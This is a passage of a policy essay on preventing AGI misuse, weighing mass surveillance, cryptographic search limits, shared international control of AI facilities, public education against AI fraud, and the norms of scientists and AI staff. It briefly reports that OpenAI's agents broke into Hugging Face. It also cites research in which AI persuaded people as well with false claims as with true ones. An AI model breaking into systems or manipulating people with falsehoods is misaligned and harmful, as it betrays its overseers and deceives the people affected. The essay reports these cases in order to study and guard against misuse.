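Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that cheap and easy "recipes for ruin" are extremely unlikely. Many people assume the friendly version without arguing for it. One argument in its favour is that any easy catastrophe would already have happened naturally over billions of years. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, while someone who understands the science can search deliberately. He also points out that a one-kiloton explosion releases only about as much energy as $50,000 worth of electricity, so energy isn't what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

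None of this shows that a recipe for ruin exists, and experience so far is mildly reassuring. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique from the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that terrible acts look feasible and some people want to commit them, yet they have not happened. Either such acts are harder than they look, or the people who want to commit them are less competent than we think, or existing precautions work better than we think. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but nobody died when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, because it used a harmless vaccine strain. AGI makes this record less reassuring because it might supply the skill that Aum lacked.

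The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention as a lottery, when researchers could instead map technologies in advance and avoid the dangerous branches. Funders of biological research could do more of this. But malicious people could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies, so its most useful parts would have to stay secret.

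The Forum critique also argues that few people want a global catastrophe. Governments can bargain with a terrorist group that has political aims, and cults that want destruction for its own sake are rarer and probably less capable. That is true, but Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the number of such people matters little. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would use the weapon. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, which might be one with a pathogen or hundreds with easily made bombs. If each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely, the chance that 8,000 people are enough is proportional to log₁₀ 8,000, or 3.9. With 4,000 people it is proportional to 3.6, so halving the number of willing attackers lowers the risk by only about 8%. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5 or 10%.

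This arithmetic also weakens one of Ćirković's arguments against surveillance. He thinks totalitarian government makes some of its victims want to destroy the world, and he names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, and even if he is right, doubling the number of willing attackers would raise the risk by only about 8%. The harm a totalitarian government does to everyone else is a much better reason to fear it.

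### Whether defences or surveillance could stop the attacks

If defences were good enough, nobody would need to watch the whole population. Bostrom favours developing protective technology, such as better disease monitoring and air filters, before dangerous technology, but he does not expect this to work against every weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is similarly pessimistic, because defences would have to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Against pathogens, though, defences have a major advantage over surveillance. Filters, masks and fast vaccines save lives no matter who released the virus, even if it escaped by accident, but nothing comparable protects a city from a nuclear explosion.

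The strongest case for surveillance is preventing the release of a pathogen that could kill billions, but the system would have to be nearly perfect to do that. If each of the 8,000 people tried once and the system stopped 99.9% of them, eight attacks would succeed. With easy nukes, that could mean eight ruined cities, which would be horrifying but would fall short of Bostrom's definition of devastation. With the pathogen, one successful attack would be enough to meet that definition. To have a 90% chance of stopping everyone, the system would have to stop about 99.999% of attempts.

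How many attacks surveillance could prevent depends on what an attack looks like beforehand. A camera worn around the neck might recognise bomb parts, but it would have trouble distinguishing dangerous virology from vaccine research. Most alarms would be false, as they are when AI companies screen their users. The Forum critique adds that attackers can fool image-recognition systems, and that governments that trusted the system might neglect other precautions, such as vaccine stocks, which would seem like a waste of money until the system failed.

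Watching everyone also does harm when it works and nobody abuses it. The Forum critique draws on the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that people need privacy to develop new ideas, because these often challenge accepted opinion and are fragile at first. Someone who knows that an officer may be listening will avoid saying odd things, and may eventually avoid thinking them. Keeping the surveillance secret would not solve this for long, because secret programmes tend to leak. Secrecy also makes blackmail easier. Bostrom accepts that people might become more guarded and conventional, but he also expects less crime and perhaps more trust between strangers.

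### When governments are the misusers

The most serious objection is that governments may misuse AI themselves. Any system that can find a terrorist among millions of people can also find a journalist's source or the organiser of a strike. The government running it has a reason to look for those people, because they threaten its hold on power.

A system's purpose can also widen without any plot. In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, a phone app and token that recorded who had been near whom during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ministers said that only contact tracers would use the data, and within a year nearly four in five residents were taking part. In January 2021 the government told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it later confirmed that they had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited this use to seven kinds of serious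 crime. Such extensions are hard to resist because few people object to catching murderers. The public would have even more reason to trust a system that prevented pandemics, and officials would find plenty of other good uses for it.

Until recently, surveillance also took a lot of labour. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, or one for every 180, plus a large network of informers. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. It can also encourage authoritarian practices in democracies, where police departments already use software to predict crime. Ordinary chatbots can help design surveillance systems. In tests reported in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance.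 One request was for a system to recognise faces in 500 live camera feeds at once.

AGI could remove another restraint on dictators, which is their need for soldiers, police officers and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. If AI did that work and identified dissenters before they could organise, revolt would be much harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country or coalition far more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become a world government in practice. With no competitors, and with AI to enforce its constitution, it might last an extremely long time. Dictatorships have usually ended through revolt, splits among the rulers, defeat in war or the leader's death. Surveillance and AGI together could make most of these less likely, and an AI system could keep enforcing a leader's orders after the leader died.

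*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disagrees, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Foreign hackers and AI agents can attack them from a distance, and secret police can't intimidate AI agents as they do people. Their own AI systems may prove impossible to control, and automation may leave many citizens unemployed and angry. Some of this is plausible, but an insecure regime isn't necessarily short-lived or gentle, and a government that fears hackers and its own unemployed may watch people more closely.

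Whether universal surveillance would be worth the danger depends on

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × harm of a catastrophe > increase in the chance of lasting tyranny × harm of that tyranny

Suppose surveillance lowers the chance of a catastrophe this century from 2% to 0.5% but raises the chance of a lasting worldwide dictatorship from 5% to 8%. The increase is twice as large as the reduction, so surveillance is worth it only if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as the dictatorship. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the catastrophe Bostrom describes could leave most of humanity alive and free to rebuild, and a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might well be worse.

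Bostrom replies that a surveillance system a government designs carefully in calm times might make tyranny less likely than a crude one it rushes to build after an attack. The reply has some merit, because frightened legislatures do pass sweeping laws. However, it depends on the careful system staying careful after an attack, when officials who already had the cameras in place would only need to relax the rules.

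### Watching fewer people and seeing less

Governments can avoid much of the danger of surveillance by watching only the bottlenecks in making a weapon. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not own DNA synthesis machines. Governments could also check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and track key equipment. An AI provider follows the same principle if it investigates only dangerous requests. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some weapons and may stop working as technology spreads. But they burden thousands of specialists instead of billions of people, and they would help against the threats that worry experts most now.

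Cryptography can further limit what investigators see. In 2010, while looking for bank robbers in the American Southwest, the FBI obtained lists of the phones that had been near several of the robberies. The lists contained more than 150,000 numbers, nearly all belonging to innocent people. The Forum critique describes a method developed by Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford that would reveal only the numbers that appear on more than one list. In a simplified version, two agencies hold secret numbers *a* and *b*. One raises each phone number *x* to the power *a*, and the other raises the result to the power *b*. They keep only the remainder after dividing by a huge prime number, so that outsiders can't work backwards. Since (*x*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*x*ᵇ)ᵃ, the same phone always produces the same scrambled value, whichever agency goes first. The agencies can then see which values occur on several lists and work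 together to unscramble only those, since neither can unscramble anything alone.

A DNA company could use a similar method to compare orders with a secret list of dangerous sequences, without the company seeing the list or the list's owner seeing harmless orders. This works only if someone can write down exactly what to look for, and no list could cover every dangerous conversation about virology. For such cases, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories afterwards, so that no person reads the innocent conversations.

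Both methods protect people's data, but neither controls what the system searches for. A government could add a banned pamphlet to the list or instruct the AI monitor to report plans for a protest, and the system would find these just as efficiently. Independent inspectors would therefore have to see the search criteria and check that nobody had changed the software. Bostrom's version, "structured transparency", partly meets this need by requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. Nielsen would like researchers to develop a "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees for liberty as well as safety. He is encouraged that Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency (NSA) seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals, considering how much they know. But technology companies can't arrest anyone, and a future government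 could change the laws the NSA works under.

### Courts and expiry dates

The history of the Patriot Act shows how much legal limits on surveillance can do. Congress passed the law about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its Section 215 let the FBI demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court interpreted this as permission for the NSA to collect the records of millions of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The court required analysts to have reasonable suspicion about a number before they searched the records for it. In early 2009 it learned that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard.

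The public found out about the programme in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. A federal oversight board reported the next year that it could not identify any investigation of a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised it. Congress had extended the section several times since 2005, but when it came up for renewal again in June 2015, Congress voted to end the bulk collection.

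Courts and expiry dates eventually worked, but only after a leak made the programme public. Until then, judges heard only the government's side, and most of the public did not know what Congress was renewing. Any monitoring of AI misuse should therefore have a court that hears an opposing lawyer, published figures on searches and errors, and an expiry date, with renewal only if the government can show results. These limits work only if the government obeys its courts. A dictator would ignore them, so they protect against gradual abuse much better than against a coup.

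### Dividing the power among several states

Sharing control among several governments could guard against one that ignores its courts. A proposal for "multi-sovereign deterrence" would put most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, which would develop advanced AI there and monitor how everyone used it. So that nobody had to trust the organisation completely, member states would hold remote off switches, and a minority of perhaps 30% could shut down a dangerous project. As a last resort, a state could attack the facilities, which would be built in remote places to limit casualties.

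A low threshold suits the power to shut down the facilities. If it took six of 20 members, any six could halt an attempt by the organisation or a large country to seize control. They could also threaten a shutdown to extract money or favours, which would become a serious problem once hospitals and banks depended on the facilities. The right to bomb the facilities is more dangerous, because a state might act on a false alarm.

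Governments that share a monitoring system should have to agree before any of them can search people's data. Suppose that nine governments share a system and each independently has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse it. If any of them can search the data alone, the chance that at least one abuses it is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If six have to agree to each search, the chance that enough of them want to abuse it falls to about one in 16,000. The true chance of six wanting to abuse it would be much higher, because governments influence each other and allies often want to watch the same people. Forethought proposes the same six-of-nine rule for the encrypted weights of its joint project.

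The multi-sovereign proposal divides the power to stop AI much more carefully than the power to monitor it. An organisation would monitor every interaction between AI systems and the outside world and share knowledge of AI-made technologies among its members. People ask AI about their illnesses, debts and political opinions, so the organisation would read those conversations too. It could learn more about some people than the Stasi did, without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

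### A few hundred data centres or everyone

Inspecting data centres differs from watching everyone only if the inspectors do not access users' conversations. An inspector who counts chips, checks a training run or tests a model's safeguards learns about machines, not people. The companies and governments that own the sites have lawyers who can challenge unreasonable demands in court. A few hundred sites need few inspectors, and the public can find out who they are and what they do. Companies would still screen their own users for dangerous requests, but the state would see a conversation only when there was specific evidence against someone.

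The risk of AGI misuse justifies that kind of inspection, even for someone who thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is improbable. Universal surveillance would need much stronger evidence, namely that an easy means of mass destruction exists or is close, that no bottleneck or defence would stop it, and that the people running the system could not use it to impose a tyranny, but nobody has shown any of these.

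Better training methods will make it harder to keep inspections out of people's homes. As training requires fewer chips, the number that triggers an inspection would have to fall, and it would eventually cover home computers. Legislators could guard against this by setting a minimum size for the sites inspectors may enter and requiring a new vote to lower it. Below that size, a government would have to rely on defences, on control of materials such as synthetic DNA, and on ordinary warrants against people it has reason to suspect.

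## Teaching people to recognise and resist misuse

A fraudster who runs a model at home, where no provider or inspector can see it, still has to deceive someone to get paid. Public education can make that harder if people learn to recognise AI-made fraud and manipulation and to check messages before acting on them.

Checking who is behind a request is a different skill from recognising a fake, and often a more useful one. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong got a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's finance chief in Britain. He suspected fraud, but dropped his doubts after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, and he sent the criminals about $25 million. Phoning the finance chief on a number he already had would have exposed the fraud, however convincing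 the fakes were.

### What schools and employers teach

Finland has one of the oldest national media literacy programmes. Euronews (2025) reports that its schools began teaching the subject in the 1970s, when lessons covered how to interpret radio and television. The OECD's *Media literacy education system* dates the first media education curriculum to a 2004 action plan. Children now start at age three, according to Euronews (2026).

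The national core curriculum of 2014 is the framework for this teaching. It made every teacher, including maths and sport teachers, responsible for teaching "multiliteracy", the ability to obtain, process and verify information, as a former head teacher explained in the magazine D+C. EACEA's *6.8 Media literacy and safe use of new media* adds that pupils meet media literacy within subjects such as history, visual arts and health education.

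Finland is now adding AI literacy to its teaching, though in 2025 its education experts were still working out how. Nina Penttinen of the Finnish National Agency for Education told Euronews that pupils need to understand how AI works and to write texts without it. Generation AI, a Finnish research programme that develops teaching materials on AI, won an EU award in June 2026, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Europe's best AI literacy initiative for education comes from Finland* (2026).

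Better Internet for Kids (2026) reports that about 82% of Finns have basic digital skills, the highest share in the EU. This figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Finland's lessons prevent fraud. Finland also has highly selected teachers and trusted schools, so another country could copy the curriculum and benefit less.

For adults, the main legal requirement in Europe is Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. It originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares this wording with the amended version, which since 27 July 2026 has only required companies to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

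The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says that the stricter duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened small ones. It requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. It also suggests that public authorities draw on existing guides, including an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reads the new text as an obligation of means, under which a company must act but does not break the law just because its staff learned little. The practical change may be small, since the old version asked only for a company's best efforts.

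Article 4 has had a bigger weakness from the start, at least for preventing misuse. It covers people who operate AI for a company but leaves out the people whom criminals use AI to deceive. A bank with a chatbot must train the staff who run it, but it does not have to train customers, who may get calls from a cloned voice. An accounting office that uses no AI has no duty under Article 4, even if fraudsters target it every day.

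### Trials of inoculation

Psychological inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people a weakened form of manipulation so that they resist the real thing later. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes its two parts as a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a refutation given in advance. Some inoculations address a single false claim, while others teach people to recognise a technique, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options. Teaching people to recognise techniques makes more sense against AI, which can produce new false claims faster than anyone can refute them.

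The best-known trials tested videos of about 90 seconds that used humorous, made-up examples. According to The Communication Initiative, the researchers ran five randomised studies with 5,416 Americans and repeated one of them with another 1,068. They then showed two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and tested 22,632 users. The Harvard Chan School reports that viewers were 5 to 10% better than a control group at identifying misinformation.

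*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) gives the strongest average effect on YouTube as Cohen's *h* of 0.13. Cohen's *h* measures the difference between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

If half of the people who had not seen the video answered correctly (*p*₂ = 0.5), an *h* of 0.13 means that about 56.5% of those who had seen it did. This improvement is small, but the cost per viewer is low if millions of people watch.

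A newer trial on Instagram found a much larger effect. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 375,597 British users were shown a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. In a quiz, treated users were 21 percentage points better than controls at spotting manipulation in a headline, and the effect lasted five months. But the quiz sample was only 806 people, and the quiz used one invented headline. People who answer a quiz inside an advertisement may also pay more attention than most. Google funded the study through Jigsaw, its unit that works on online threats, which is a good reason to want an independent replication.

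Recognising a trick in a quiz is easier than noticing it unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether the skill carries over to a feed like those people use every day, and found that inoculation had limited effect. In five further studies with 7,286 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation, but they did not get better at telling true from false unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

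More active methods have a mixed record too. In the online game Bad News, players produce misinformation themselves. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) uses research on the game to argue that AI literacy courses should let people experience mild manipulation, because this protects them better than hearing about it. But *Re-examining the bad news game* tested the game with Indian headlines and found that players became no better at telling true headlines from fake ones, as most earlier studies had also found. Building a national AI course around this method would be premature.

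Protection also fades. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, found that reminders make it last longer. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* recommends a reminder about ten days after the first message. A school can arrange that fairly easily, but a government that buys advertisements would have to keep paying to reach the same people.

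### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing offers a better test, because researchers can see whether people click without having to ask them. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly divided staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page. The page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about that particular email. People in the fifth group, the control, saw only an error message.

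Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, but the choice of email mattered far more. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. An attacker can therefore gain much more from a better story than the hospital gains from training its staff, and AI makes it easy to write and test many stories.

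In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, so most of those who seemed careful at first were not reliably careful. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no visible difference either. Employees who had finished it in the past month did about as well as those who had not taken it for over a year.

The results were poor partly because hardly anyone read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, but finishing a plain text page brought no such benefit, which suggests that the exercise itself taught them something.

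Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of volunteers who spent several minutes on the lesson, had more favourable results, but the gains were short-lived. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security quizzes returned to their old level within four or five months, and one in which the improvement disappeared after a month.

The content of the training may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment that compared ordinary rules for spotting phishing with mindfulness training. Ten days later, people with the mindfulness training were less likely to fall for a fake request for their university password than people who had learned the rules or received no training. This is only one experiment, but a habit of slowing down should also remain useful after any particular list of warning signs goes out of date.

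HR Dive reports that the researchers who ran the hospital trial would put more effort into technical protection. They recommend two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. A password manager compares the web address with the one it has stored, so a fake page's appearance makes no difference.

### Spotting synthetic faces and voices

Training people to spot AI-made faces helps slightly. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, researchers randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or a control group. The trained group did 2.79 percentage points better afterwards. It got better at recognising synthetic faces but worse at recognising real ones.

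Natural ability also helps. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 people with exceptional face recognition skills were better at detecting synthetic faces than 381 others. A passport office could hire such people, but the rest of the public can't acquire this ability. The researchers' training pointed out flaws that image generators leave in pictures, but developers have a strong incentive to remove those flaws.

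Fake voices are no easier to detect. In a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues, listeners caught fake speech 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only a little. Someone who gets a panicked call in a relative's cloned voice has much less time to think than those listeners had.

### When the AI can answer back

Most of these trials tested people with a fixed headline, email or picture, whereas a chatbot can respond to their doubts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

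The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Forty-three of the debaters returned after practising for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It lost this advantage only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed.

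The AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims were roughly as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt the other party had lied or made things up.

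These results weaken the hope that better-informed people will see through manipulation. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). Labels may not help either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that marking a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. They conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy the models. That is a problem when the person deploying the model is a fraudster.

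In follow-ups after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which may ease concern about lasting changes in political belief. A short-lived effect can still be useful to a campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election, or to a fraudster who needs a victim to stay convinced only until the money has gone. In another of the experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

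None of this directly tests education, because nobody had taught the participants to resist. They were also paid volunteers discussing ordinary politics, and most people would not give a stranger 14 minutes. *AI Watchdog* notes it is unclear whether inoculation works in conversations that mix helpful and manipulative messages. Given the finding about speed, it may be worth teaching people to leave a persuasive conversation and check its main claims before they decide anything.

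### Where one failure is enough

How much a small improvement is worth depends on the kind of attack. Suppose that a company has 100 employees, criminals send each of them a convincing message, and training cuts the share who fall for it from 10% to 8%. In one case the message is a fraud that costs each victim $1,000. In the other it lets an intruder into the company's network, and a single victim is enough. If the employees decide independently, the results are:

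| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of victims | 10 | 8 |
| Expected loss from separate frauds | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance that at least one employee lets the intruder in | 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 99.997% | 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 99.98% |

The same training cuts fraud losses by a fifth but barely reduces the risk of a break-in. To get that risk below 10%, the company would have to reduce each employee's chance of falling for the message to about one in 950. No training in the hospital trial came close to that. Real attackers can also try more than once. UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) estimates that roughly 15,000 potentially malicious ones could get past even a filter that works 99.9% of the time.

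Education helps against harms that add up across many victims, such as scams, blackmail and many kinds of persuasion. If a million people each become slightly harder to cheat, criminals collect less money. Education does little against harms that need only one failure, such as the release of a pathogen that can start a pandemic.

The odds are better when one person's success can protect everyone. If an employee reports the message quickly, the security team can delete it from the other inboxes. If each of the 100 employees has a 1% chance of reporting it in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Raising each employee's chance to 2% increases this to 87%. Companies might therefore get more from teaching people to report suspicious messages than from trying to prevent every click, provided that someone acts on the reports before the first victim's mistake causes any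 damage.

### Blame, distrust and outdated lessons

Critics object that education shifts responsibility from companies and governments to victims. Ho and colleagues note that their own institution tells staff to be a "Human Firewall". If an employee clicks a phishing link, it is easy to blame the employee and forget that the company let one stolen password open the whole network. Training also takes time and can cause stress. Insurers and regulators often require it despite little public evidence that it works, according to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*.

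Education doesn't have to come with blame. The hospital promised staff that their results would not affect their jobs, and in other studies employees who volunteered for interviews mostly liked the exercises. The law can also make whoever is best able to prevent the harm pay for it. Since October 2024 British payment firms have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. This gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. But they can still refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, and a bank might point to warnings the customer ignored. Regulators should make sure that banks don't use safety campaigns as an excuse to refuse refunds.

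Some evidence supports the worry about distrust, since the people who learned to spot synthetic faces became worse at recognising real ones. Even a small loss matters when fakes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures are fake, and training raises the share of fakes people catch from 60% to 70% but lowers the share of real pictures they accept from 80% to 75%. They would catch one more fake but wrongly reject about 50 more real pictures. This distrust could also make it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

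Inoculation seems to do better on this point. *AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that people got better at telling reliable from unreliable content without becoming more distrustful in general. However, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, raised serious doubts about an earlier, widely cited meta-analysis.

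*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a similar benefit from briefing people on the strategies that misinformation relies on. The experiment, run in July 2026, had a target of 750 American participants in five groups. About 15% of those assigned to the strategy briefings dropped out, mostly while reading them, compared with 8% in the other groups. The people who stayed may have been more patient than average, so the benefit may not extend to less patient people, who also need protection.

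Lessons on spotting fakes also go out of date. A child who learned in 2023 to look for badly drawn hands in AI-generated pictures has a skill that is now nearly useless, and may trust a picture because the hands look right. Finland's 2014 core curriculum predates today's chatbots, but its central idea of verifying information is still useful because it does not depend on how fakes look. The same is true of calling back on a known number or agreeing on a family password for emergencies.

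Criminals will adapt to these habits. They may break into a colleague's real email account or persuade a victim that there is no time to call. Organisations can make checking less dependent on memory by building it into their procedures, such as requiring a second person to approve every large payment. If each of two people has an independent 10% chance of believing a fraudulent request, both will believe it only 1% of the time. The true figure will be higher, because a message that fools one careful person will often fool another, and the second may approve the payment because the first did. The second person should therefore contact whoever supposedly asked for the money rather than rely on the first person's word.

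## Public knowledge, professional norms and political pressure

Teaching people to check suspicious requests mainly protects those people, but education can also protect others. A microbiologist who recognises a weapons project can refuse to work on it or report it, and an engineer can make a model harder to abuse. Voters who understand the danger can press for monitoring of developers and agreements between states.

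### Codes of conduct for life scientists

Biologists have relied on professional norms for much longer than AI engineers have. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists generally complied, and the next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. But the organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, so the rules dealt with accidents.

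Norms about misuse came later and reached fewer people. From 2004 Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando held seminars for a few thousand life scientists in more than a dozen countries. Most of the scientists had thought little about biological weapons or the treaty that bans them. Giulio Mancini and James Revill surveyed 57 European universities in 2008 and found only three with a dedicated biosecurity module. In 2021 Chinese, American and other scientists published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles that institutions can build into their own codes of conduct.

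Nobody has shown that such codes prevent attacks. Attempts are too rare for researchers to measure an effect, so studies measure awareness instead. Staff of the Soviet weapons programme kept working after their government had signed the ban, although one institute director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the programme's size. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines and knew the dangers better than almost anyone.

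Professional ethics may have kept one scientist from helping al-Qaeda make anthrax. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, the group had to abandon its laboratory in Afghanistan in late 2001. Yazid Sufaat, who ran the work, then asked a microbiologist at an Indonesian institute to help restart it, and the man refused. His reasons are unknown, and fear of prison would explain the refusal equally well. Scientific and medical training did not keep others out of the programme. Sufaat had a science degree from a Californian university, and Ayman al-Zawahiri, who oversaw the programme, was a surgeon.

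Professional norms do the most good when a plot needs many specialists. If it needs three, and each has a 30% chance of reporting being approached, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that nobody does. If AI can do the work of two of them, that chance rises to 70%. As AI gets better at biology, protection will therefore depend less on the norms of biologists and more on those of the people who build and guard the AI.

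### What AI company staff can do

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It is a single sentence, as Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* notes, and asks the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Notebookcheck later reported more than 1,290. They include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

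The letter came a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the employees want tools that would make a slowdown possible if it becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, despite CNN's headline. The letter also does not commit anyone to refuse work. That made the letter easy for companies to support. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), says the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

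The letter is about AI that speeds up AI research, so it would affect misuse only indirectly. Slower development of frontier AI would give defenders longer to prepare for each new ability, but it would not affect criminals who use existing models. Verifying a slowdown would require largely the same tools that inspectors need to monitor training runs.

The signatories could also refuse to do particular tasks. They number about a quarter of the 5,000 technical researchers that Scher and colleagues think the leading companies employ, though not all the signatories are researchers. A company could hardly ignore a refusal by that many people.

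Another letter dealt directly with misuse. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. When a government misuses AI, staff who refuse to help may be among the few people able to obstruct it. But one company's refusal achieves little if a competitor takes the contract, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A norm that staff share across companies is therefore much more useful than one company's policy.

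Staff also need a way to act on what they know. A protected right to report outside the company might have helped the OpenAI employees whose leaders overruled them before the Tumbler Ridge killings, but more training would not have.

### From a message to a vote

The political route has more steps. Information has to change people's beliefs, those beliefs have to affect how they vote, the votes have to change the law, and the law has to reduce misuse.

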